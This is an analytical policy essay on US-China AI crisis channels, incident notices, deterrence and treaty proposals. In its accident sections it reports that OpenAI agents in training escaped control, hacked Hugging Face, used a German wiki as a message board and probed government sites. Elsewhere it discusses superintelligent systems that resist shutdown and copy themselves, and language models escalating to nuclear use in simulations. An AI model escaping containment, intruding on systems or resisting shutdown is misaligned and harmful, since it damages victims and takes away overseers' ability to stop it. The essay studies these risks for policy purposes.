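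In June 2017 Russian military hackers released destructive software, later called NotPetya, against companies in Ukraine. It spread worldwide, damaged companies in Russia too, and caused about $10 billion in damage by an American estimate. A quick warning about such runaway software might have been useful, but Russia is not known to have given one. To do so, it would have had to admit to the attack, which it still denies. An autonomous military system that escaped control during a secret operation would put its owner in the same position.

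### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. By the time of publication, the company had removed the intruder, told law enforcement and worked out that autonomous agents were responsible, but it did not know which model they ran on.

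OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day, apparently without realising that its own agents were the source. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in. Hugging Face therefore knew about the break-in at least four days before OpenAI knew it had caused it.

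The American government could have learned from law enforcement by 16 July that AI agents had carried out an attack, but before 20 July no developer could have told it whose agents they were. The White House was monitoring the case by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The FBI declined to comment that day (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

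On 16 July Washington could have told Beijing only that unidentified agents had attacked a company. The notice might also have sounded like an accusation, because Hugging Face thought the attacker could be using a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an unrestricted model that anyone can download, and the best downloadable models are Chinese. On 20 July Washington could have said whose agents they were, but by then the intruder was gone and the story was about to become public. China could have used a few days' warning to search its own networks for the same agents. The United States would have gained little beyond some credit for candour, and would have confirmed to its main rival that a leading American developer had lost control of its agents.

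On balance, a notice would have done little for either side in this case, but it would have mattered much more if the victim had been a Chinese bank or ministry. Hugging Face's log of the attack recorded more than 17,000 events. A Chinese security team that found something similar and traced it to American computers might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency. For several days Washington could not have admitted the accident, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. It would have been more useful for Beijing to ask about the attack and for Washington to reply that it was asking every large American developer to check its systems. Participants in Shoker and colleagues' workshop likewise saw hotlines as a way to establish who or what was responsible for an escalation. An AI channel therefore needs a procedure for making enquiries as well as for admitting accidents, and each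 government needs to know whom to call at its own companies.

Later disclosures fit the prediction that accidents stay hidden longer when no victim raises an alarm. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and that the company kept quiet about it for weeks. In late September, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agents had also targeted American government sites. OpenAI may have needed time to search its records because it had so many agents. But its part in the break-in that a victim had already announced became public within days of the company discovering it.

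Publicity brought OpenAI official scrutiny. Mack (2026) reports in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* that fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands from Congress for information. These are ordinary ways to hold a company to account, and the public would lose something if disclosure always brought immunity. But they also give the next developer a reason to delay disclosure until it is certain, or until someone else finds out.

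### Getting the news to the government

A government cannot report an accident that its companies have not reported to it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days, but within ten if someone has died and within two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one purpose of these reports. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the reporting period starts once a provider knows of a possible incident and finds it at least reasonably likely that its system caused it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

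That starting point suits a regulator but would be too late for a crisis channel. At Hugging Face, the dangerous period was when nobody knew the cause. A company could spend those days investigating in good faith before the reporting clock even started.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to state authorities, who would have to pass them to Washington before Washington could tell Beijing. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These rules cover damage to networks in general, and it is uncertain how they would apply to a Chinese model that caused trouble elsewhere. Still, Beijing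 may hear of a Chinese accident days before Washington hears of an American one. If so, Washington would be more likely than Beijing to stay silent because it did not yet know of an accident, and Chinese officials used to the shorter deadline might take that silence for concealment.

Better domestic reporting would be worth having even if the two governments told each other nothing, since officials need to know about accidents in their own country. It might also make accidents harder to hide from other countries, because more people would know about each one and one of them might disclose it.

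### Designing the notice

The most complete published plan for the channel is *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It proposes a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange routine information about risks and rules, set procedures for notices, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as a stray autonomous boat.

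The plan borrows its format from the yearly maritime talks between the two defence ministries. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 over Taiwan, and a dialogue with four functions and several subgroups is not especially narrow. Introducing it in phases, as Godek and Elmgren propose, reduces this problem. Review after the event has the best evidence behind it, because the Soviet complaint about voyages off Crimea led the US Navy to change its conduct. A government can also discuss an accident that everyone already knows about more easily than it can be the first to disclose one.

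Definitions usually lead to proposals for severity levels. The nuclear industry has had a scale from 0 to 7 since 1990, and its record suggests that the level should not determine whether a government sends the first notice, because people rarely know how bad an accident is while it is happening. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami. It raised the rating to 5 six days later and to 7, the same as Chernobyl, only on 12 April.

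The four health questions are a better model for a first notice because an official can answer them with incomplete evidence. An AI version could ask whether a system is acting outside its developer's control, whether it could have reached another country's networks, whether someone could mistake its actions for a government's, and whether the developer is still unable to stop it. If two yes answers were enough for a notice, the Hugging Face incident would have qualified on 20 July, because the agents had escaped control and might have reached networks abroad. A severity rating could follow once investigators knew more, and could determine who should attend the review.

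A notice also does less harm to the sender if it can warn without confessing. For years the US National Security Agency secretly exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Windows software. After hackers stole its tool, the agency reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, two months before North Korean hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack. Many computer owners had not installed the repair, but those who had were safe, and the agency had not publicly admitted anything. An AI notice could similarly describe what to look for and leave the cause for later. The recipient would be less able to judge whether the event was an accident, so such a notice suits a danger to civilian networks better than a military scare.

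Aviation offers a way to protect people who report their own mistakes. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has collected the reports since 1976 because pilots did not trust the regulator that could suspend their licences. Shoker and colleagues mention similar measures for AI, including trusted third parties, anonymous data and confidentiality agreements. They do not settle what would count as an incident or how to ensure accurate reports without exposing trade secrets or users' data.

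A 2015 law has given some legal protection to American companies that share information about software weaknesses. The law was due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress acted, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that a lapse could change how companies judge the risk of disclosure.

Anonymity would be hard to arrange between two governments. Only a few companies train frontier models, so Beijing could probably guess which one a notice described. A recipient could instead promise to keep a notice confidential for a fixed period and not to impose sanctions for anything it learned only from the notice. The sender would see a public breach of either promise at once and could stop sending notices. It would be much harder to catch a recipient that secretly used the technical details to attack systems with the same weakness.

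### Announcing a training run

Ruhl's proposed agreement would also require advance notice of major training runs. When he wrote in 2024, an executive order required American companies to tell the US government about such runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the government would now need another source for that information.

A government could report a planned training run without admitting failure, but the notice would serve a different purpose from notice of a missile launch. Launch notices exist because a rival could mistake a missile for an attack within minutes. A training run can take months and is unlikely to be mistaken for an attack. Reporting one would aim to prevent a slower kind of alarm, in which one government discovers late that the other has a much stronger model and rushes to catch up.

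Daley argues that such an exchange would appeal to both sides only if each expects development to continue, doubts that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and thinks an emergency response to a surprise would do more harm than secrecy would do good. If a lead could be decisive and lasting, a warning would weaken it, so the leading country would have no reason to take part, even though the country behind might welcome notices.

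For example, suppose that the leader values a lasting advantage at 100 and thinks a secret training run has some chance of producing it. Announcing the run would alert the rival and halve that chance, but mutual notices would also calm relations, which the leader values at 5. The leader should then announce only the runs least likely to produce the advantage, those with less than a 10 percent chance if kept secret. At 20 percent, secrecy is worth 20 and openness 15.

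Even two willing governments would have trouble trusting each other's notices. In Daley's version, laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. Advance notice of training would then need much of the same monitoring as a cap on training compute.

Notices about military exercises with autonomous craft would be closer to the launch notices of 1988, because the other side can see the craft and could misread what they do. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that such a machine may, without malfunctioning, do something its commander would not have wanted, since nobody can foresee every situation it will meet. Its owner might be unsure afterwards whether there had been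 an accident. A notice given the day before, stating the area of the exercise and a safe distance to keep, would not require the owner to decide that.

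## Which AI dangers do such measures leave untouched, and could limits ever enforce themselves?

A notice about a military exercise helps because both governments want to avoid fighting over a misunderstanding. Many of the dangers people fear from AI do not come from such misunderstandings, and some may develop faster than governments can talk.

### Accidents and races

Hotlines and notices are best suited to military accidents that a rival might misread, but they work only if someone has time to use them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that armed forces may mistake an error for a deliberate act, and that automation may leave them less time to check. If an autonomous boat fired by mistake, its owner might need ten minutes to work out what had happened, while the other side's automatic defences could fire back within seconds. The owner's message would arrive too late to prevent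 the first exchange, though it might still prevent the next one.

The message may also reach a commander who relies on AI for advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes experiments in which five language models made decisions for imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate at the start, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), two copies of Anthropic's Claude treated each other's threats as credible, yet neither backed down. They reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, among the fastest escalations in the tournament. Nothing real was at stake in these games, so they provide little evidence of how officers would use such advice. But they give some reason to doubt that clearer messages always calm a crisis.

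Developers in an AI race cut safety work because they fear finishing second. A hotline does not slow the race, because it changes neither that fear nor the reward for winning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to do safety research together.

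Notices of progress could make an AI race safer or more dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which governments are unsure what their rivals can do, so a fast, open race might be safer than a slow, opaque one. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, summarises an older model that supports his worry, in which developers who know more about a rival's progress may skimp more on safety. A company that learns it is one month behind might drop a two-month programme of tests that it would otherwise have finished. A notice is likely to calm a government that had overestimated its rival and alarm one that had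 underestimated it.

### Systems that nobody can stop

A warning about an AI system that has escaped control is useful only if the recipient can still act on it. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system far cleverer than people would have reason to resist being switched off, whatever its goals, because it could not achieve them afterwards. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to keep it running.

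A few days could matter a lot even with a less capable system. OpenAI took at least four days longer than Hugging Face to learn that OpenAI's agents were behind the July break-in. If an escaped system doubled its number of copies every six hours, one copy would become more than 65,000 in four days. An early notice might let the other country disconnect its networks while only a few copies existed. A notice on the fourth day would come too late to prevent most of the losses.

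Sharing ways to prevent the escape would help more. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues see this as a precedent for sharing methods of controlling AI. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposes that both countries publish their research on control, and argues that the United States might gain by publishing even if China did not, because Chinese models would become safer. Such an exchange would need no inspectors. But a developer in a hurry may not use a method that slows it down, and no known method is sure to control a system much cleverer than its makers.

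### People outside the agreement

Accords between governments do not restrain criminals and terrorists, who are not parties to them. James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' volume that advanced AI is less likely to upset the nuclear balance than to help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The US and China could use a shared channel to warn each other about such a group, and would have little reason not to. But they might not know about the group until people fall ill. Preventing an attack depends on what models will help people do and who can obtain them, which are matters for limits on AI to address.

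It is also uncertain how much AI adds to what such groups could already do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that measuring this requires comparing people who have AI assistance with similar people who have only ordinary sources.

The spread of *model weights* makes control harder still. Anyone with a copy of these internal numbers can run the model on suitable computers. A government that learns of a theft can warn others to prepare, but it cannot get the weights back. Some developers also publish their weights. The Center for American Progress notes that free, downloadable models are central to China's AI strategy, and that the Trump administration has exempted such models from its own pre-release checks. A notice of publication would therefore cover an act that neither government currently forbids.

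When a state deliberately uses AI to do harm, a hotline has no misunderstanding to clear up. The state's rival can send a warning, as Washington did over Russian hacking in 2016, but the attacker already knows what it is doing. It may even use the incident channel to pass off its attack as an accident. Some deliberate uses would never become a matter between the two governments. Rendall and colleagues fear, for example, that superintelligence could help a ruler establish a lasting dictatorship at home.

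### A prize that endangers the winner

Limits could address more of these dangers, but a government usually has something to gain by breaking such limits. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a ban on developing superintelligence would be an exception. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, the race would be disastrous even for the winner.

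The first danger is war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent to a rival's AI project might attack the rival's data centres before the project was complete. It might hold off if it did not know how far the project had got, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. It might also hold off if it expected to win the race, but then the two powers would be so close that neither could pause for safety without risking falling behind.

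The leading state might avoid war and still lose control of its AI, since a system that could overwhelm every foreign army could also overwhelm the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive lead would probably require a sudden jump in AI ability, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even an obedient system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, and in the United States this could end democracy.

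In the game tables used earlier, this argument changes *T*, the payoff to a state that breaks an agreement while its rival keeps it. Suppose that a safe victory is worth 5, a disaster is worth −15, and mutual restraint is worth 3. Racing alone is then worth more than mutual restraint only if leaders put the chance of disaster below 10 percent. At 5 percent, racing alone is worth 4, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, it is worth only 1, and they should prefer restraint as long as they expect the same from their rival.

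Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*, another name for the assurance game. They illustrate it with these payoffs, rearranged here so that the payoff to the state choosing the row comes first.

| | Hold back | Race |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far from perfect verification could be enough. It would mainly establish some initial trust, which would grow as each state saw the other keep the agreement.

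But the 11 percent figure depends on domination by a rival (0) being only slightly worse than a race (1). Domination is much worse in another of their examples, where the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control of a superintelligence. It believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. It therefore races. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would do the same, and a government is unlikely to be that sure without good verification.

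Roussel and colleagues show how the answer changes with the size of the feared disaster. In their model, a state can pause or race. Racing makes it more likely to win, but a win by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing catastrophe for both states. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. The table applies their formulas to two equally advanced states that are fairly certain about what it takes to build superintelligence.

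| Cost of a catastrophe | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does |

In the bottom row, a limit would enforce itself without trust, but the states may not be equally advanced. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both followed the same policy, and the loss from a catastrophe is 3. The leader then does better to pause, while the state behind does better to race, because the leader's pause gives it a real chance to overtake. If the United States is ahead, it therefore has reason to doubt that China would match a pause, even if both feared a catastrophe equally.

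### What leaders would have to believe

The model assumes that a catastrophe would do the same objective harm to both states, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments may hold different beliefs about that harm. An agreement depends on what leaders believe, and they may not believe that superintelligence is possible. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. They note that such disbelief would make a preventive war less likely but would also make leaders careless about losing control.

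Other leaders may accept that the danger is real but expect to manage it. If one government puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, then under the payoffs above the first faces a prisoner's dilemma and the second an assurance game. The more worried government then has reason to race too, because it cannot expect its confident rival to hold back. Some officials might race even if they were worried. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

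A ruler who expected to control the system personally might also see the third of Katzke and Futerman's dangers as an attraction, because the system would give him power over his own country. The argument from self-interest assumes that what endangers a state also endangers the people who decide for it, which may not be true here.

Even governments that agreed superintelligence was dangerous might disagree about where the danger begins. They would have to stop before reaching it, but nobody knows where that point is, and each more capable model would bring profit and perhaps a military advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 41 percent. A government that goes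 too far towards superintelligence may notice only benefits until it is too late, whereas one that neglects its hotline can see what it has lost as soon as the line fails.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different way to give states a reason to show restraint. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI, and they want to turn this into a system of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or the supply of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, which might improve themselves very quickly.

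Under this scheme, whose name recalls mutual assured destruction, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. The threat of sabotage also lowers the expected payoff from racing. In a prisoner's dilemma where a successful race is worth 5, restraint 3 and a failed race 1, a state should hold back if it expects sabotage to succeed more than half the time.

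Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, object that restraint may be no better for a state than being sabotaged. The state loses its project either way, and if stopping and failing are equally bad, it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state that keeps racing would also have to pay for protection and would face increasingly severe attacks. This makes failure worse than stopping, but only if the state believes that its rival will keep escalating.

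The scheme requires each side to see what the other is doing and to be able to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja think both are possible now, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and security at most laboratories is lax. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is less optimistic that each side can see enough. Chips and data centres are visible, but a new algorithm may matter as much, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with how cheap its model was. Progress may also come in sudden bursts and at many sites. Spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets, so the monitoring could itself provoke a confrontation.

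A government that missed a rival's breakthrough might lose the race, and one that mistook an ordinary cloud service's stockpile of chips for a secret bid for superintelligence might attack for no reason. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 percent chance that a rival makes such a bid, and that intelligence agencies detect 80 percent of bids but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of years without one. An alarm would then have only about a one in four chance of being correct. Yet a government that expected to lose everything by waiting might still strike, and its rival, knowing this, might strike first. Schelling described this reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

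Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, whether or not anyone adopts their scheme. They expect self-improving AI to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also want governments to discuss what would provoke sabotage, begin with mild measures, and gradually add inspection. Their first point is fair, since a frightened government might attack a rival's project even if it had never heard of the scheme. It is harder to show that open threats would make such attacks less likely. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the thresholds for sabotage are unclear and cannot be monitored, and expresses doubt that sabotage would deny a rival progress.

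Deterrence also conflicts with good security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But much of the security that stops foreign saboteurs also stops thieves from stealing a model's weights. To reassure China or the United States, a government might have to leave its best model easier for criminals to steal.

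Other researchers want to make winning matter less. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. If resilience also reduced what a winner could do to the loser, limits would be easier to keep. In Roussel and colleagues' model, cutting the winner's advantage by 30 percent halves the severity of catastrophe needed for two equal states to begin to trust each other, from about 1.6 to 0.8. Fearon thinks the winner's real advantage is already smaller than many fear, because a nuclear power could use decoys and other countermeasures to preserve its ability to retaliate. But Karl Mueller notes in the same volume that leaders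 act on what they believe, so even an unfounded fear of a disarming attack could lead to war.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and firms that would use watermarks, separate hardware or other standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Firms would join and comply to keep access to valuable markets and government contracts. This might make the standards largely self-enforcing for companies, but states would still have to be willing to exclude violators, including their own firms.

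### What officials say they believe

American officials have mostly justified racing by pointing to China. An interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause as well (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was firmer on 8 September 2026, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

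These remarks fit both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma, because neither man said what the United States should do if it were sure that China would stop. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is consistent with his dismissal of catastrophe fears. It suggests that he sees a large prize and gives little thought to the possibility that winning could ruin the winner.

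His administration has nevertheless acted as if some models were dangerous. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These steps are better evidence of concern than a speech, because they delayed the country's own leading companies. But a government might take them because it fears hackers, without believing that anyone could lose control of superintelligence. Bessent's agenda for talks with China similarly included keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

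Chinese leaders speak more readily about losing control. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body led by Beijing, Xi Jinping said that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party has a selfish reason to mean it, since a rogue system could threaten its rule by causing chaos across the country. The center also suspects that Beijing worries more about American laboratories than about its own. If this American inference about Chinese thinking is right, Beijing might want limits on American developers but see less need for them at home.

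The state broadcaster CCTV published a post consistent with this before the September talks. CCTV asked the two sides to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and said that Washington should first prove that any rules would bind American companies. It also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Many observers took the post as a statement of China's conditions. The two sides would find it difficult to agree on what counts as a genuine threat, because people in China use several definitions of "loss of control", as the researcher Zilan Qian has noted.

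Whether China is racing at all is disputed. Rendall and colleagues find little in its public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Roussel and colleagues, however, cite Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment. American officials could easily treat such a plan as proof of the Chinese government's intentions, even though it only shows a company's ambition.

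Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety, since revoked, and the safety institutes that several countries founded. A step that required some sacrifice from Beijing would be better evidence of this fear than either country's speeches. The clearest such step would be to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Some experts read Xi's speech as a sign that he might do so if security problems arose.

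## Should AI accords begin with measures that need no verification?

Most people who have written about American and Chinese talks on AI accept that the two governments need a way to communicate in an emergency. But some see this channel as a first step, some see it as the only step worth taking for now, and others want to negotiate limits immediately.

### The case for talking first

Ruhl wanted to start with accords like those of 1963 and 1971 partly for tactical reasons. He argued that an agreement on incidents would not immediately touch delicate subjects such as American export controls on advanced chips. He presented a hotline as a backup for when prevention fails, not a substitute for it.

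*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) proposes regular meetings between technical experts from the two governments. The experts would compare ways of testing AI models for a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, without the two sides trading concessions. Limits on releasing models might come up later, once the meetings had built some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander base their proposal on the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, in which each president affirmed a policy he already favoured and the two sides negotiated only the announcement.

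Lima also shows the weakness of this approach, since a promise to do what one would have done anyway changes nothing. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, responds to this problem with "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons but learns from the other how to do it. Exchanging methods could change behaviour without any obligation, because a developer may be willing to test for a danger but not know how. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

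He also expects American officials to learn about their Chinese counterparts from the talks. They cannot take a Chinese assurance at its word, but they can often tell from a long technical conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This is evidence of competence, which a country needs to control its AI, but it is weak evidence that the country will choose to do so.

At a Brookings event in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage and that he preferred standards and guidelines. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for arms control negotiations.

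### Talks without a treaty

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American free-market think tank R Street Institute, welcomes talks and crisis channels but warns against binding agreements, citing two treaties. Japan announced in 1934 that it would quit the 1922 naval treaty, and the other parties were left with fleets planned around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it.

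The naval example is the weaker of the two. Japan left openly, with two years' notice, and by 1934 the United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed, so its own budgets had also limited its fleet. The Soviet case is a fair warning against limits that nobody can check. R Street puts AI limits in this category because a model's number of parameters, or internal numbers, is a poor guide to what it can do. But the main treaty proposals would count chips and calculations, which inspectors can at least try to measure.

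Chris McGuire worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and earlier on arms control with Russia. MacCarthy and Schonander cite him as someone who would use the dialogue to negotiate constraints on both countries. But in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit in May, McGuire argues that Trump should not seek an agreement on AI safety at the summit. He wants a dialogue confined to safety, together with export controls tight enough to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China might then fear American AI enough to accept limits on itself in return for even "modest constraints" on the United States. Until then, he thinks, China would probably not keep an agreement, and the United States could not verify one.

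McGuire's evidence about Chinese intentions comes partly from the Geneva talks of 2024, where Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. That was only one meeting, but it fits China's long reluctance to discuss arms control. It is less clear that his strategy would work, because it requires America's lead over China in AI to grow, and by one measure that lead has shrunk. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent in October. McGuire could reply that Washington never closed the loopholes he complained of. Even so, a country that is far behind has equally strong reasons to want limits on the leader and to break its own. McGuire relies on superior American AI to detect violations and on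 the fear of reprisal to deter them.

### The case for limits now

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a plan from MIRI's technical governance team. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the cap considered earlier. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be housed in a monitored building.

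They argue against waiting mainly because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what developers train, which would require much more intrusive checks. Delay would also let chips spread and give governments time to build secret data centres.

Better training methods would erode this cap, as they would any other. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If methods improved threefold each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research and check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They concede that the political will for all this does not exist.

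Supporters of such a treaty differ on smaller steps. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against taking them first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. Scher and colleagues, however, say governments could set up AI hotlines today. As a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, they also sketch a path that starts with joint declarations, moves to secure lines and notices of large training runs, and ends with limits. They object to postponing work on limits until the smaller measures have succeeded.

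### The case against both

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control between hostile states must fail, because enemies will not give up weapons they need for their political aims, and by the time they are willing to, they are no longer really enemies. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, extends the argument to a century of American practice. She holds that negotiations cannot by themselves improve relations, and that the United States observes treaties its adversaries ignore when compliance becomes inconvenient.

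In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against AI arms control with China. An inspector would have no inventory of weapons to count, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email. They want Washington and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people for as long as the West controls the supply, which they estimate will be five to ten years.

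Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power cannot be inspected or capped, yet they want to control who gets it. A government that can track chips well enough to keep them from China could also count many of them for a treaty. They admit that smugglers and cloud services already evade the controls, which is a problem for both export controls and treaty limits. Gray's argument is weaker against a hotline, because a government can keep one without giving up anything it needs for its aims.

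### What Beijing has said

On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new dialogue with the United States would be enough of a framework to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue and other channels, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as calling the exchanges "integral to the vision" of stable relations that the two presidents had agreed on in May.

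Guo did not say whether notices should come before limits, but his answer is compatible with starting small. So is the view of Fudan University's centre, which expects that a shared understanding of bottom lines and a sustained dialogue must come before any breakthrough. But if the dialogue is part of the relationship, Beijing may suspend it when relations worsen, as it has suspended military talks. And if binding rules belong at the United Nations, the bilateral talks may never lead to negotiations on limits, especially while Trump opposes global rules.

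### What came first in the Cold War

The dates of Cold War agreements give little support to a common argument for small accords, that they build the contacts, habits and shared vocabulary that later limits need.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1958 | Talks on a nuclear test ban open in Geneva |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline memorandum signed |
| 5 August 1963 | Partial test ban signed |
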